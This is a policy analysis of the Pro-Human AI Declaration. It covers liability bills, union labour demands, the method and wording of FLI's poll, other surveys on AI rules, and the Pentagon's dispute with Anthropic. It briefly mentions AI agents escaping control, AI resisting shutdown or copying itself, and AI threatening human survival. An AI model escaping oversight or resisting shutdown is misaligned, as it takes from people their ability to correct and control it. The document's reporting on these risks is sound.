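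Safe harbours for AI companies have had some support. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the Illinois bill would protect a developer that hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. The bill's threshold for critical harm includes 100 deaths or serious injuries, so a developer that was only careless could escape liability for the kind of disaster for which FLI wants strict liability. NBC News reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect developers from many civil lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use.

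A reasonable argument for this kind of bargain is that a company that fears lawsuits has an incentive not to write down what its tests found. ARI (2025), an AI policy group, notes that immunity can in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices. But the Illinois conditions seem to require little of the developer in return for the protection it gets. Publishing a report doesn't make a model safe, and the victims of a careless release would lose their claim.

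The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI's creators liable, and he rejected exemptions (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he said the government wouldn't be a "liability shield" for the laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The Declaration uses the same phrase, though it's a common one. In November the White House's Super Intelligence Force softened this position a little by urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would presumably reduce penalties from regulators and leave victims free to sue.

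Bessent's position is close to "Developer Liability", but it depends on courts being able to assign blame under existing law, and Weil and others doubt they can. It also conflicts with "Independent Safety Standards", because a lawsuit comes after the harm.

### Useful products and small developers

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, predicts that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The best argument for this is that a company pays for the harm it does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a free chatbot persuades 1,000 people with chest pain to go to hospital in time and wrongly reassures ten others, who die. The company earns little from the thousand and faces ten lawsuits. Its safest choice is to refuse medical questions, even though more people would die as a result.

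LawAI, a legal research group, replies that strict liability "would merely require" companies "to pay for the harm they cause". Companies will take too much risk if other people bear the harm. This argument is convincing for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, since few customers would miss that ability. It's less convincing for medical advice, which is a good reason to reserve strict liability for catastrophes and judge everyday products by whether they were defective.

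Small developers have a stronger complaint about the AI LEAD Act. The act covers software that uses statistical models to make predictions, and it defines a "developer" to include anyone who codes such a product, even for personal use. A student who publishes a free pollen forecast could therefore face the same kind of lawsuit as Google. FLI tries to avoid this by limiting its product liability bill to frontier developers. Its summary of the bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that start-ups and university researchers won't be liable.

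The bill falls slightly short of that promise. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has used more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model *or* if it controls a general-purpose model that could cause severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. A start-up with a companion chatbot might meet the second test. Firms that build products on someone else's model can also share liability if they helped cause the harm. If such a firm bore 5% of the blame for a $10 million injury, the victim might be able to collect the full amount from the firm, which would then have to recover $9.5 million from the developer. FLI's bill on catastrophic harm is narrower. A developer must meet both tests, and the bill's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists firms further down the chain as exempt.

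The Project Liberty Institute anticipated this sort of trouble when it published a reservation that some of the Declaration's liability provisions needed elaboration. It didn't specify which ones, but it offered to help with the work, so its doubts seem to be about the drafting, not the aim. Four months later, FLI's two model bills differed on whether a small firm that uses a large company's model should share the liability.

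## What the unions asked for

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached a supplemental statement to its signature, with eight policies of its own. Most of them are about work, and none of the declaration's 33 principles is devoted to that subject.

### Who signed for labour

The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of unions in the United States and represents nearly 15 million people, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which the correction to Nguyen's article calls "a separate entity", signed the Declaration. The AFL-CIO itself did not, although FLI at first told The Verge that it had.

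The institute is still close to the AFL-CIO, which wrote in an email to supporters that it launched the institute in 2021 as "the labor movement's think tank". The institute also bases its statement on the federation's principles. But as a think tank, it has no members who can strike, and its signature doesn't commit the electricians' union or any other union in the federation.

Two unions signed in their own names. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has 1.8 million members (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). SAG-AFTRA has more than 160,000, including actors, broadcasters and recording artists, according to a statement to the Senate by its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. Both belong to the AFL-CIO and together make up about 13% of its membership. Nguyen also names a "Screen Writers Guild", which isn't on the list of signers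 that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). She probably meant the Screen Actors Guild, the "SAG" in SAG-AFTRA.

### The Tech Institute's eight policies

In its statement on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the need for all five themes. It calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and wants policymakers to put work at the centre of every debate about AI. It also refuses to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable" and wants workers to help decide when and how employers use the technology.

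Whether a union sees AI as inevitable affects what it can bargain for. Nurses who accept that AI will take over their hospital's triage desk can negotiate only about retraining and severance pay, while nurses who think the hospital has a choice can ask it not to buy the system. Asking an employer not to buy AI works better at a public hospital than at a publisher whose rivals have halved their costs with it, since the publisher may go out of business if it goes without.

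The eight policies are older than the Declaration. The AFL-CIO launched them in October 2025, and ADMIN Magazine's *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI* lists them in the same words. The AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to its AI principles explains what it means by each one. In a workplace, they might look like this:

1. Stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates one contract for a whole group of workers. A warehouse that wanted software to set the pace of packing would first have to negotiate the pace with the union.
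2. Guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente. She has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy, as Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Under this policy, a person would have to review any automated decision about her pay or discipline, and she could appeal.
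3. Copyright and intellectual property protections. An audiobook narrator could refuse to let a company train a synthetic voice on her recordings, or charge for it.
4. Worker-centred training. A clerk whose job disappears would get an apprenticeship instead of a two-day course in "digital skills". Unions run a large network of training centres, so they would benefit from this too.
5. A voice for workers in research and development. If taxpayers fund a robot that lifts patients, nurses would help to design it, and might point out that it doesn't fit between the beds.
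6. Transparency and accountability. A job applicant would get an understandable explanation if an algorithm rejected her. A nurse could overrule an AI system's advice about a dose without risking her job.
7. Good practice in government purchasing. A state that wanted AI to process unemployment claims would have to negotiate with its caseworkers before using it.
8. Civil rights and democratic integrity. An employer couldn't use a hiring program that screens out people over 50. The AFL-CIO also includes election deepfakes here, which have little to do with the workplace.

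### Why the Declaration has so little about work

The Declaration mentions work in only a few places. The preamble warns of AI replacing people "in most jobs", "Shared Prosperity" would spread the gains from AI, and "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work. Congress could meet that last requirement without giving unions a say, by voting to let employers automate whatever they like.

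Some of the general principles would help employees, but less than they appear to. "Psychological Privacy" forbids AI to exploit data about the emotional states "of users", but the user of the software that scores Pillion's voice is her employer. "Data Rights and Privacy" covers everyone, so it might let Pillion see and correct her scores. It might also let the narrator delete recordings of her voice, but it wouldn't help a screenwriter much, since a script about invented people is hardly personal data.

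FLI may have left out labour's demands to keep conservatives in the coalition. Many American conservatives distrust unions, and a principle on collective bargaining might have driven some of them away. This is an inference, as none of the participants Nguyen quotes describes such a trade. The secrecy of the New Orleans meeting also makes it hard to find out whether anyone proposed a principle on bargaining.

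A letter to Congress from the spring of 2026 provides some indirect evidence. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories ask for a federal minimum of protection for workers that states could exceed. The AFL-CIO signed this one itself, along with the Tech Institute and the AFT. FLI had also signed by 7 May, so it apparently had no objection to labour's demands, which makes it somewhat more likely that its partners objected. None of the Declaration's conservative organisations signed, but the letter's organisers may never have asked them. The signatories also accuse the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs", which would deter many conservatives regardless of their views on unions.

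The explanation is most plausible for collective bargaining. It's weaker for jobs, since Michael Toscano, one of the conservative signers, wants AI to work for the American worker, and weakest for copyright. SAG-AFTRA backed the Trump administration's AI framework in the month of the launch because of its protections for human creativity, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. If a Republican White House could satisfy the actors' union on this issue, conservative signers could probably have accepted a line about copyright. Perhaps nobody pressed for one because the unions already had their own list.

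### Contracts, state laws and the AFL-CIO's own campaign

SAG-AFTRA put some of its demands into a contract with the Hollywood studios. Members ratified the four-year deal on 4 June with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers can't use digital replicas to replace actors during a strike. A strike would have little force if producers could keep using replicas in the actors' place. Producers also need an "articulable business reason" to scan an actor.

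The contract is weaker on "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular actor. The producers state only that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A studio could argue that a performer that never ages or gets tired brings such value to a long series.

In California, unions pushed for nine AI bills and told Governor Gavin Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson reported that by 30 September Newsom had signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. SAG-AFTRA was one of the package's cosponsors.

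The main new law, SB 947, forbids employers from disciplining or firing anyone based solely on an automated system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If employers rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. For example, if software flags a delivery driver as slow, a manager would have to check the records before firing him, and might find that a bridge on his route was closed.

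SB 951 requires employers to add information about AI to the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. It doesn't prevent layoffs, and an employer that wants to avoid bad publicity may blame weak sales instead. Another law, AB 1883, restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions. A court may have to settle whether that covers a score for empathy. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) also lists a law, sponsored by the AFT's California affiliate, that requires public school employees to be human.

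These laws resemble the Tech Institute's second and sixth policies, but there is little reason to credit the Declaration for them. The legislature passed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, before the Declaration existed, and Newsom vetoed it. His presidential ambitions are a more likely reason for the change.

The AFL-CIO's statements also give the Declaration little prominence. At its convention in June, the federation passed *Resolution 7* (2026), in which it repeated the eight policies and promised a "broad campaign" for them. It also opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment. The resolution doesn't mention the Declaration, and neither does the spring letter to Congress.

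One difficulty for the federation is that some of its members make a good living from AI. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. The federation's construction unions formed a training partnership with OpenAI in March, the month of the Declaration. Resolution 7 accordingly demands that union labour build the data centres. *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that state leaders at the convention rejected Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres. This division might explain why only the think tank signed the Declaration, though there is no direct evidence for this.

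The three labour signers disagreed about the Trump framework. SAG-AFTRA welcomed it, while the AFT and the Tech Institute attacked it in their letter because it would "severely curtail states' ability to regulate AI".

The AFT has changed its position the most. In 2025 it founded an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI (Education International, *United States*, 2025). In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for limits on AI in classrooms and a ban on screens for the youngest pupils. The AFT's plan also includes a "tech tax", partly because AI displaces workers. In September Weingarten backed a similar bill, which would tax large technology companies to help displaced workers (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

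On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) went much further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, calling for an immediate pause on frontier AI that poses "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" and a prohibition on recursive self-improvement. She helped draft the Declaration, so it isn't surprising that these demands are close to its first theme. But her pause would end once there are "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards", whereas lifting the Declaration's ban on superintelligence would also require scientific consensus and public buy-in.

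### The case against the unions' demands

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, Xinhua reported. Economists would probably worry more about productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. Wages can't rise for long unless productivity does, and customers also lose if services stay expensive. If a company negotiates for a year before introducing a tool like the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, it loses a year of the extra output.

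How much this matters depends on whether bargaining delays new technology or discourages it. Suppose productivity would otherwise grow by 2% a year. If every new tool arrives a year late, output stays about 2% below what it could have been, but the gap doesn't widen. If companies instead invest less in new tools and growth falls to 1.5%, output is about 9% lower after 20 years.

The demands also differ a lot in cost. Checking a dismissal may take a manager an hour, and dropping software that misclassifies a hoarse voice as a lack of empathy may cost nothing. A rule that forbids replacing people could be far more expensive. The AFL-CIO argues that involving workers prevents botched systems. That is plausible for the robot that doesn't fit between the beds, but less plausible when a system works well and needs fewer people.

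Another objection is that these rules favour people who already have good positions. California's law on school staff protects teachers, but a rural school that can't recruit a physics teacher presumably couldn't put an AI system in charge of the class. Copyright rules would bring more money to a novelist with 30 books than to one with none. They could also protect the largest AI companies, because Google can afford licences that a start-up can't.

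Unions can bargain over new technology without slowing it down. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery. In return, the employers paid into a fund that protected dockers' earnings and helped older men retire early. The employers might have faced years of strikes without that deal. But the fund covered only fully registered dockers, not the casual workers beside them.

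## The opinion poll published with the Declaration

FLI tested the principles in an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting, and published the results with the Declaration. According to Nguyen, FLI ran the poll with a firm called Tavern Research.

The pollsters recruited respondents through web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. They weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, so that people from underrepresented groups counted for more. After weighting, 50% of those who had voted in 2024 were Trump voters and 48% were Harris voters, close to the actual result. The pollsters also weighted respondents by how well they did on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians, presumably so that people who gave firm opinions of them counted for less.

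The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) contains the full questionnaire. Respondents chose between two opposing statements on each of the Declaration's five themes, and then between two longer statements about AI in general. Next they rated their agreement with each principle. Finally, they saw principles in pairs and picked the one they supported more from each pair.

The ratings cover 34 items, because FLI's working text evidently still listed "Capability Honesty" twice in late February. This makes it a little more likely that AFP got its count of 34 principles from an advance copy.

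### The main results

The first six rows below come from the paired statements, and the last two from the ratings. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | FLI's position | Opposing position | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general: human control or speed | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Keeping AI under human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits | 69% | 16% | 15% |
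| Protecting children and relationships | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Liberty and data rights | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Responsibility for harms | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| Criminal penalties for responsible executives | 77% | 12% | 12% |

Trump voters and Harris voters mostly agreed. On the general question, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose human control, and 14% of Trump voters chose speed. A politician from either party could conclude from these figures that opposing all AI rules would be unpopular with their own voters.

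Although 69% supported the ban on superintelligence, only 45% agreed strongly, compared with 61% who strongly agreed with criminal penalties. Nearly a quarter weren't sure about the ban. The question didn't define superintelligence, so some of them may have been unsure what the word meant.

### Why the margin of error is 4.7 points

A margin of error covers the luck involved in who happens to be in a sample. If pollsters pick $n$ people completely at random and a proportion $p$ of them give some answer, the usual margin is

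$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95 polls out of 100, the true figure would lie within this distance of the result. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters normally quote it for $p = 0.5$. With 1,004 people it comes to 3.1 points, but FLI reports 4.7. Solving the formula for $n$ shows what that means:

$$n = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{0.047}\right)^2 \approx 435$$

FLI's poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

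Most of the difference presumably comes from the weighting. If half of 1,000 respondents failed the attention checks and the pollsters gave them almost no weight, the poll would be only as precise as a poll of 500 people. Counting one young man three times because too few young men answered also makes the poll less precise, because an unusual answer from him moves the total three times as much.

Other pollsters lose precision this way too, though usually less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026 and reported a design effect of 1.67. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of the equivalent random sample, here about 790 people. FLI's design effect is about 2.3. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for a June survey of 1,007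 likely voters that used nearly the same method as FLI's. That margin is equivalent to a random sample of about 540 people. FLI doesn't report how many respondents failed the attention checks, so it's hard to tell why its poll lost more precision. But FLI deserves some credit for publishing the larger margin of error, because a less careful sponsor could have quoted 3.1 points.

The margin of error hardly matters for the main results. For a result of 80%, it is a bit under four points, so chance alone can't explain a lead of 70 points. It matters more for smaller groups. If Trump voters made up about half of the effective sample, the margin on their 73% is roughly six points. The gap between them and Harris voters is probably real, but it could easily be ten points or twenty.

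The formula also assumes random selection, but people who join web panels select themselves. They may spend more time online than other voters, or have more experience with AI. Weighting can correct for having too few voters without a degree, but it can't correct for differences like these unless the pollsters measure them. The size of this error is unknown, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it.

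### Two packages, both written by the sponsor

On the general question, Statement A begins "AI should serve people, not replace them". It also supports human control, honest companies, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, privacy rights and accountability for harm. Statement B supports low barriers, narrow liability and freedom to build powerful systems, with markets deciding "what works".

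Choosing Statement A shows only that a respondent prefers the whole of A to the whole of B. A father who worries about his daughter's chatbot but thinks that lawsuits will ruin small software firms would probably still choose A, and FLI would count him among the 80% who support, in its summary, "strong oversight, clear limits, and corporate accountability". The results fit this explanation, because the package got more support than any of the five themes did separately. Before reaching it, respondents had also read five similar pairs, in which Statement A was always FLI's position.

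FLI also wrote the opposing case, but not as an opponent would have. Someone who wanted faster development would surely have mentioned China or cures for diseases, while Statement B refers only generally to "the benefits AI could bring". An industry group might have asked voters to choose between "letting American companies develop new treatments before China does" and "giving federal officials the power to delay them". That wording would have been just as unfair, and would probably have produced a very different result.

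All 34 rated items favour the Declaration, which is a weakness because people in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. But this doesn't seem to have raised the figures much. When respondents had to choose between opposing statements about companies' responsibility, 72% took FLI's side, and 73% agreed with the principle on developers' liability when they saw it alone. For monopolies, both methods gave 69%.

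The principle that companies should describe their systems honestly appeared twice in the poll, in the same words and 26 questions apart. Agreement fell from 83% the first time to 76% the second, and strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%. Respondents are unlikely to have turned against honesty within a few minutes, so some had probably got bored and begun clicking without reading. Strong disagreement was also higher for nearly every principle in the last three themes than in the first, which supports this explanation.

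This makes it risky to compare principles from different parts of the questionnaire. Some of the first theme's lead may be due to its position, and the 77% support for criminal penalties, a question asked near the end, may be slightly too low.

### Where FLI's summary doesn't match its figures

The Future of Life Institute introduces the results on its poll page by saying that "more than eight in ten" voters back human oversight, reject reckless development and want companies held accountable for harms. The first claim is fair, since 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems. The second is slightly overstated, because the general question got 80%, not more. The third is wrong, because the paired statements on responsibility got 72%, the two principles on liability got 71% and 73%, and criminal penalties got 77%. Accountability reached 80% only in the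 general question, where it was one part of a package.

FLI makes a smaller error further down the page, where it reports 77% support for being able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The full results show 75%, with 64% agreeing strongly and 11% somewhat.

The press release also misranks the principles. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, calls human control of AI the "most popular principle", with 83%, and puts the protection of children from emotional exploitation second, with 77%. But the principle on authority to override AI got 85%, and several others scored above 77%. Hardin seems to have taken the percentages from the ratings and the ranking from the final exercise, in which respondents chose between two principles. Human control won 70% of its contests in that exercise and child protection 69%, the two best results. The mistake looks careless rather than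 deliberate, since it understates FLI's best result by two points.

The final exercise is the most informative part of the poll, because respondents couldn't agree with everything. An average principle wins half its contests. The ban on superintelligence won 43% of its contests, and only seven of the 33 principles did worse. The principle that AI should empower its users won 51%, and the one against designing AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown won 61%. So voters seem to prefer limits on dangerous features to a ban on a type of AI that many of them may not recognise.

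The results are also awkward for the unions. Sharing the benefits of AI won 33% of its contests, and requiring democratic support for decisions about work and society came last with 30%. Two-thirds of respondents agreed with each of these when they rated it alone, but they cared more about keeping control of AI and protecting children.

Nguyen reports that the poll's results ranged from 69% to 80%, but those figures cover only the paired statements. Results for the individual principles ranged from 66% to 85%.

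### What other pollsters found about AI rules

When other pollsters asked about the general choice between safety and speed, their figures were not much lower than FLI's. This suggests that FLI's wording did not create its majorities on that issue.

In 2025 Gallup asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. The corresponding figures in FLI's poll were 80%, 10% and 10%. Gallup's options were much shorter than FLI's, did not mention children or monopolies, and each stated its own drawback. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on America's technological rivalry with China, so it had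 no obvious reason to want this result.

Mentioning China doesn't seem to change many minds either. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Yet 79% of Americans told Gallup that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most of them apparently either don't think this requires giving up safety rules or would accept the risk of falling behind.

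FLI's figures were lower than those of some independent pollsters. In its poll, 72% agreed that independent safety standards and oversight should govern AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of requiring companies to meet independent standards, even if that slows development. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September, after the news about OpenAI's escaped agents and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, so opinion may have changed. FLI also gave respondents a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of adults in July supported federal power to block a risky system, slightly more than the 77% in FLI's poll who supported independent review of highly autonomous systems.

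The best check on FLI's figures for human control is a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults in late September from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection rather than open sign-up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same of promoting innovation. Respondents rated each aim separately, without reading an argument for either. FLI's poll was right about support for human control, despite its loaded wording.

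Support drops below 80% when people are asked about regulation as such. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a June poll for The Center Square, a news service, 45% of registered voters said there was too little government regulation of AI, 23% said the amount was about right and 13% said there was too much. Support may be lower partly because the word "regulation" makes people think of bureaucracy, while almost everyone likes the word "safety".

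The same difference affects how bipartisan the results look. On Gallup's question about safety rules, Republicans were only nine points behind Democrats, at 79% and 88%. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said it had, a gap of 24 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in the September survey, in which 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was moving too quickly. FLI's 16-point gap falls between Gallup's and the other two. Majorities of both parties agree with FLI in every case, but a well-funded opponent could reverse a Republican majority of 53% much more easily than one of 79%.

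### Do voters want to ban superintelligence?

FLI's question about superintelligence let people agree or disagree with a ban, but not choose something milder. When other pollsters offered a milder choice, many people took it. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also says in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

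These questions were about AI in general, so someone could want to slow most AI down and prohibit only superintelligence without contradicting themselves. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, shows more clearly how the alternatives offered affect the results. In the institute's June poll, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The same voters' answers could therefore lead to a headline that most Americans support a ban or a headline that most reject one, depending on the alternative the pollster offered.

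FLI's own survey from October 2025 had found something similar. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of the respondents must have supported both. These answers can be consistent, since a person can prefer strict rules and still accept a pause if no rules are coming.

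The 69% is likewise best understood as the share of voters who would accept a prohibition, many of whom would be equally happy or happier with strong regulation. It still suggests that superintelligence lacks the public buy-in the Declaration requires. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later study that supports this, in which the communications firm Bryson Gillette found that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. But a senator who voted for the Sanders–Casar bill, with its permanent ban and 20-year sentences, couldn't rely on the 69%, because FLI asked about a conditional ban and didn't mention prison for people who break it.

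Voters' fears also differ somewhat from FLI's. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the second danger.

### How much voters care

FLI didn't ask how important AI was compared with other issues. Someone could agree with all 33 principles and still vote solely on petrol prices, so the poll can't show whether a candidate would gain or lose votes over the Declaration.

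Fox News came closer in May 2026 by asking registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% called it extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. But respondents can call an issue urgent without giving up anything else they want. Many of them would probably say the same about housing and health care, and Congress can't put every issue first.

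Other surveys suggest that the public is uneasy about AI but not hostile to it. In March, 57% of respondents told Blue Rose Research (2026) that AI was moving too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. Later in the year, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 52% of adults thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good. The share who thought it did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, with the largest increase among adults under 30. People with mixed feelings can sincerely support safety rules and still change their minds if an advertisement persuades them that a bill would take away a tool they use at work.

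Another problem for FLI is that many voters who want rules don't expect the government to make good ones. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in the same week as FLI's poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Slightly fewer, 59%, doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share of Democrats who doubted the government had grown by 20 points since 2024, while the share of Republicans had shrunk by nine, so some of this distrust is probably about who is president.

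Neither party had gained a clear advantage on AI by the autumn. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could be trusted to do a good job.

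## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and US AI rules at the launch

By the week of the launch, the US military and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, were in dispute over which people should control AI. FLI's pollsters had asked voters whether people should stay in control of AI, but had not asked which people. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 4 March 2026, the day FLI released the Declaration, the company received a letter in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk".

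### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

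Anthropic let the military use its AI in ways that ordinary customers couldn't, such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out cyberattacks. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, such as a drone picking out a vehicle and firing without a person's approval. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire isn't autonomous in this sense, even if AI helps to steer it.

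Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It can't see what the military types into Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. If an officer had broken the rules, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak. The limits didn't worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

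In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

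Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

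Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) explained in an order of 26 March that this would have barred a company from being a defence contractor if it used Claude to run its customer service chatbot.

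### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted the wording about lawful purposes but said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would run the models on its own cloud servers, use its own safeguards and involve security-cleared employees. Within days, after criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

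The Pentagon refused Anthropic's limit on weapons but accepted OpenAI's, which applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic wanted limits that would stay in place if the policy changed.

In a memo to his staff, which later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the public messaging about them "straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer. The deal did let OpenAI run its model on its own servers and watch for misuse, which Anthropic had not been able to do.

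### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. A foreign manufacturer that hid a back door in a router would be a typical example. No US company had received the label before. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo in which an under secretary, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. In court the government retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that it didn't trust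 a company that had criticised it in the press.

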